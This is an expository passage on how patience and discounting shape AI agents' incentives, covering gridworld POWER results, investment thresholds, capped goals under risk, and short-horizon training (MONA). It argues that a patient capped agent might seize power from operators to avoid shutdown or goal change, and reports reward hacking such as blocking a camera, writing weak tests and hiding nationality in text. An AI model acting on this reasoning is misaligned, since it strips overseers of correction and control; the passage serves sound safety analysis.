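Researchers have also computed POWER in gridworlds, where an agent moves between cells or stays put. They gave each cell a random reward between 0 and 1 and averaged over many draws.

In a maze with $\gamma = 0.01$, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. All the junctions had roughly the same POWER, because the agent's return depended almost entirely on the cells it could reach immediately. With $\gamma = 0.99$, POWER was highest in a few cells near the centre of the maze. One of these was no more than seven steps from any other cell. Another junction had just as many exits but was at least ten steps from the bottom right corner, a distance that matters when later rewards count for more. POWER also shifted from local junctions to central positions on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

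The experimenters suggest that far-sighted agents might end up competing for the same few positions, but they draw no firm conclusion because their experiments had only one agent. A bound from Turner and colleagues suggests that in a maze those positions would give little advantage. If an agent can move back and forth between two states in one step, and rewards are between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, neighbouring cells differ by at most 0.01, and cells ten steps apart by at most 0.1. A patient agent can walk from a poor position to a better one but can't return from shutdown, so irreversible choices matter much more to it than its place in the maze.

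### The patience threshold

A simple investment problem shows how patient an agent has to be before it gives up reward now for more later. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 at every step, starting now. Alternatively, it can spend $d$ steps preparing, with no reward, and then have $R$ at every step forever. The values are

$$\text{take 1 now: } \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{invest: } \frac{\gamma^d R}{1-\gamma}$$

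The agent invests when $\gamma^d R > 1$, or

$$\gamma > R^{-1/d}$$

If preparing takes ten steps, the threshold discount factor is about 0.93 when preparing doubles the reward and about 0.63 when it multiplies the reward by 100.

| Reward after preparing, $R$ | 10 steps of preparation | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | never | never |
| 2 | 0.933 | 0.993 | 0.9993 |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.955 | 0.9954 |
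| 100,000 | 0.316 | 0.891 | 0.9886 |

The bottom row matches the gain in welfare from Barrington's super-beneficiaries. An AI that summed the welfare at each step would spend ten steps preparing to create them even at a discount rate of 0.4. If it summed the square root of each step's welfare instead, $R$ would be about 316 and the threshold about 0.56. If its goal were capped at the humans' present welfare, $R$ would be 1 and it would never have a reason to prepare.

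The calculation leaves open what the preparation involves. An agent could spend the ten steps building a solar farm, earning people's trust or planning a coup. Patience makes all of these more attractive, provided they eventually bring more of what the agent wants.

A deadline can rule out preparation entirely, which a discount rate can't do. Suppose the agent weighs the next $T$ steps equally and ignores everything after them. Preparing for $d$ steps to multiply the later reward by $R$ is then worthwhile when $R(T-d)$ is greater than $T$. If preparation takes ten steps and doubles the reward, $T$ has to be more than 20. If $T$ is ten or less, ten steps of preparation are never worthwhile, however large $R$ is. An agent with no deadline and $\gamma = 0.5$ will still prepare for ten steps if the reward afterwards is more than 1,024 times as high.

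### A capped goal at risk

The "never" in the table assumes that an agent with a capped goal will keep its reward if it does nothing. Suppose instead that its reward is capped at 1 per step and that each step carries a 1% risk of losing the reward forever. The agent could remove the risk by spending ten steps on preparation, which would bring no reward but also carry no risk. The values are

$$\text{carry on: } \frac{1}{1-0.99\gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{secure the goal: } \frac{\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma}$$

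At $\gamma = 0.9$, carrying on is worth about 9.2 and securing the goal about 3.5, so the agent accepts the risk. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the values are about 50 and 90, so it secures the goal. The agent's choice changes at a $\gamma$ of about 0.97. With a risk of 0.1% per step, this threshold rises to about 0.99, but for any constant risk, however small, a patient enough agent will give up ten steps to remove it.

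Patience can also make a capped agent willing to gamble. If the preparation might fail and leave it with nothing, the agent would accept a chance of failure of up to about 44% at $\gamma = 0.99$ and up to about 91% at $\gamma = 0.999$. This is consistent with the earlier result that an agent whose cap is 99% secure attempts a takeover only when it is almost sure to succeed, because 99% was then the chance that the quiet option would meet the whole goal. Here it is the chance of getting through a single step, and the chance of getting through 100 steps is only about 37%.

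So a cap removes the agent's reason to seek more but not its reason to protect what it has. Whether this threatens people depends on where the risk comes from. If the 1% is the chance of a flood, the agent might build a wall. If it is the chance that the agent's operators will change its goal or switch it off, the agent might remove the risk by taking power from them.

### Why utilitarians don't usually discount welfare

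Utilitarians usually refuse to give welfare less weight just because it comes later. A headache next year will hurt as much as the same headache today, and if everyone counts equally, there is no obvious reason to count people less because they are born later. Even if welfare lost only 1% of its weight each year, one person's happiness today would outweigh the same happiness for 23,000 people a thousand years from now.

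Utilitarians can still prefer an early benefit because a later one might never arrive, or because people in the future may be richer and gain less from the same resources. These are reasons to expect less welfare from the later benefit, not to value that welfare less if it does occur.

In the example of the capped goal, the 1% risk enters the formula in the same way as discounting by 1% per step. But they affect an AI's behaviour differently, because an agent can try to reduce a risk, while a discount rate is part of its goal. An AI that counts all times equally and faces a 1% risk at every step has a strong reason to remove that risk. This reason doesn't apply to an AI that discounts by 1% per step and faces no risk.

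Counting all times equally makes a welfare maximizer extremely patient, which gives its critics a real reason for concern. But this patience doesn't come from summing. The sum determines how the AI combines the welfare it counts, and the horizon determines which welfare it counts. A goal can sum welfare and have a deadline, and a capped goal can last forever:

| | Ends soon | Never ends |
|---|---|---|
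| **More is always better** | as much welfare as possible before Friday | as much welfare as possible over all time |
| **Capped** | 32 paperclips by Friday | at least 100 units of welfare at every moment, forever |

Only the goal in the top right is a welfare sum in the full sense. An AI with that goal has reason both to acquire more resources and to protect what it has, while the AI in the bottom right mainly has reason to protect what it has. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible over all time would be just as patient as the one in the top right.

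Goals that cover only what happens before Friday give an AI little reason to start projects whose benefits come later, but it might still take control if it could do so by Wednesday and use its power on Thursday. A deadline also removes reasons for restraint. An AI that wanted as much welfare as possible before Friday might hand out a village's seed grain as food, because the hunger that followed would fall outside its goal.

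### Short-horizon training

Researchers have tried to make AI systems safer by limiting how far ahead training rewards them for looking. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses such a limit against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. It targets hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later reward.

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval trains each action only on its immediate reward, which is equivalent to setting $\gamma$ to 0. An overseer adds to that reward by rating how useful the action seems for the future. In the investment problem, an agent trained this way would take the reward of 1 now unless the overseer rated a step of preparation higher. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but training favours only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

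In one test, an agent on a small grid had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the task as soon as it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera could push in two boxes and score twice. Agents with a longer optimization horizon were more likely to learn to block the camera, while the fully myopic agent with accurate approval ratings from its overseer pushed in one box as intended. When the ratings were less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well.

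The method also worked on a language model that wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that bad programs could pass. With short-horizon training, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote programs that did better on the researchers' tests.

Approval has to come from the overseer's judgement of the plan, not from its results. In another test, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the new text. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in its wording. Short-horizon training prevented this, except when the researchers based approval on the loan decision that a fixed copy of a model made from the rewritten text. The rewriting model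 then signalled nationality through the tone of its summaries.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tests an overseer that is itself a trained model. In the original project's data for the camera task, ordinary training led to hacking 91.5% of the time, and short-horizon training with perfect approval led to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath's best run with a learned overseer produced no hacking, but produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that has barely learned to push one box into the hole may not have learned to cheat either, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

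Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as writing a program that contains the answers to the tests. So developers have to keep each step small enough that an agent can't do unacceptable damage in one action, which gets harder as agents become more capable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that a very powerful agent could still exploit the approval itself, but that short-horizon training should leave much less room for gaming the reward.

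Short-horizon training can also make an agent less useful, because the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to understand. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they thought posed limited risks. Developers also have reasons to lengthen horizons. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports that training on records of long computer tasks improved results on all 12 benchmarks. This shows that long tasks are valuable training material, but it doesn't measure how much less useful short-horizon training would make an agent, because learning from long examples is different from receiving rewards for distant results. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that deployed agents still stop at the end of each episode and wait for a person to start the next one, and it proposes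 designs that would keep operating without forgetting.

An AI trained with a short horizon may also still learn a goal with a long one. Farquhar and colleagues say their method removes an incentive for long-term hacking but can't rule it out, since a model may have picked up other motives elsewhere in training. Suppose an overseer approves each action according to how much it seems likely to increase total welfare over the coming centuries. Training would reward the AI one step at a time, but the AI could still come to care about total welfare over that whole period. It would then have a patient agent's reasons to seek power, even though its training used a discount rate of 0.
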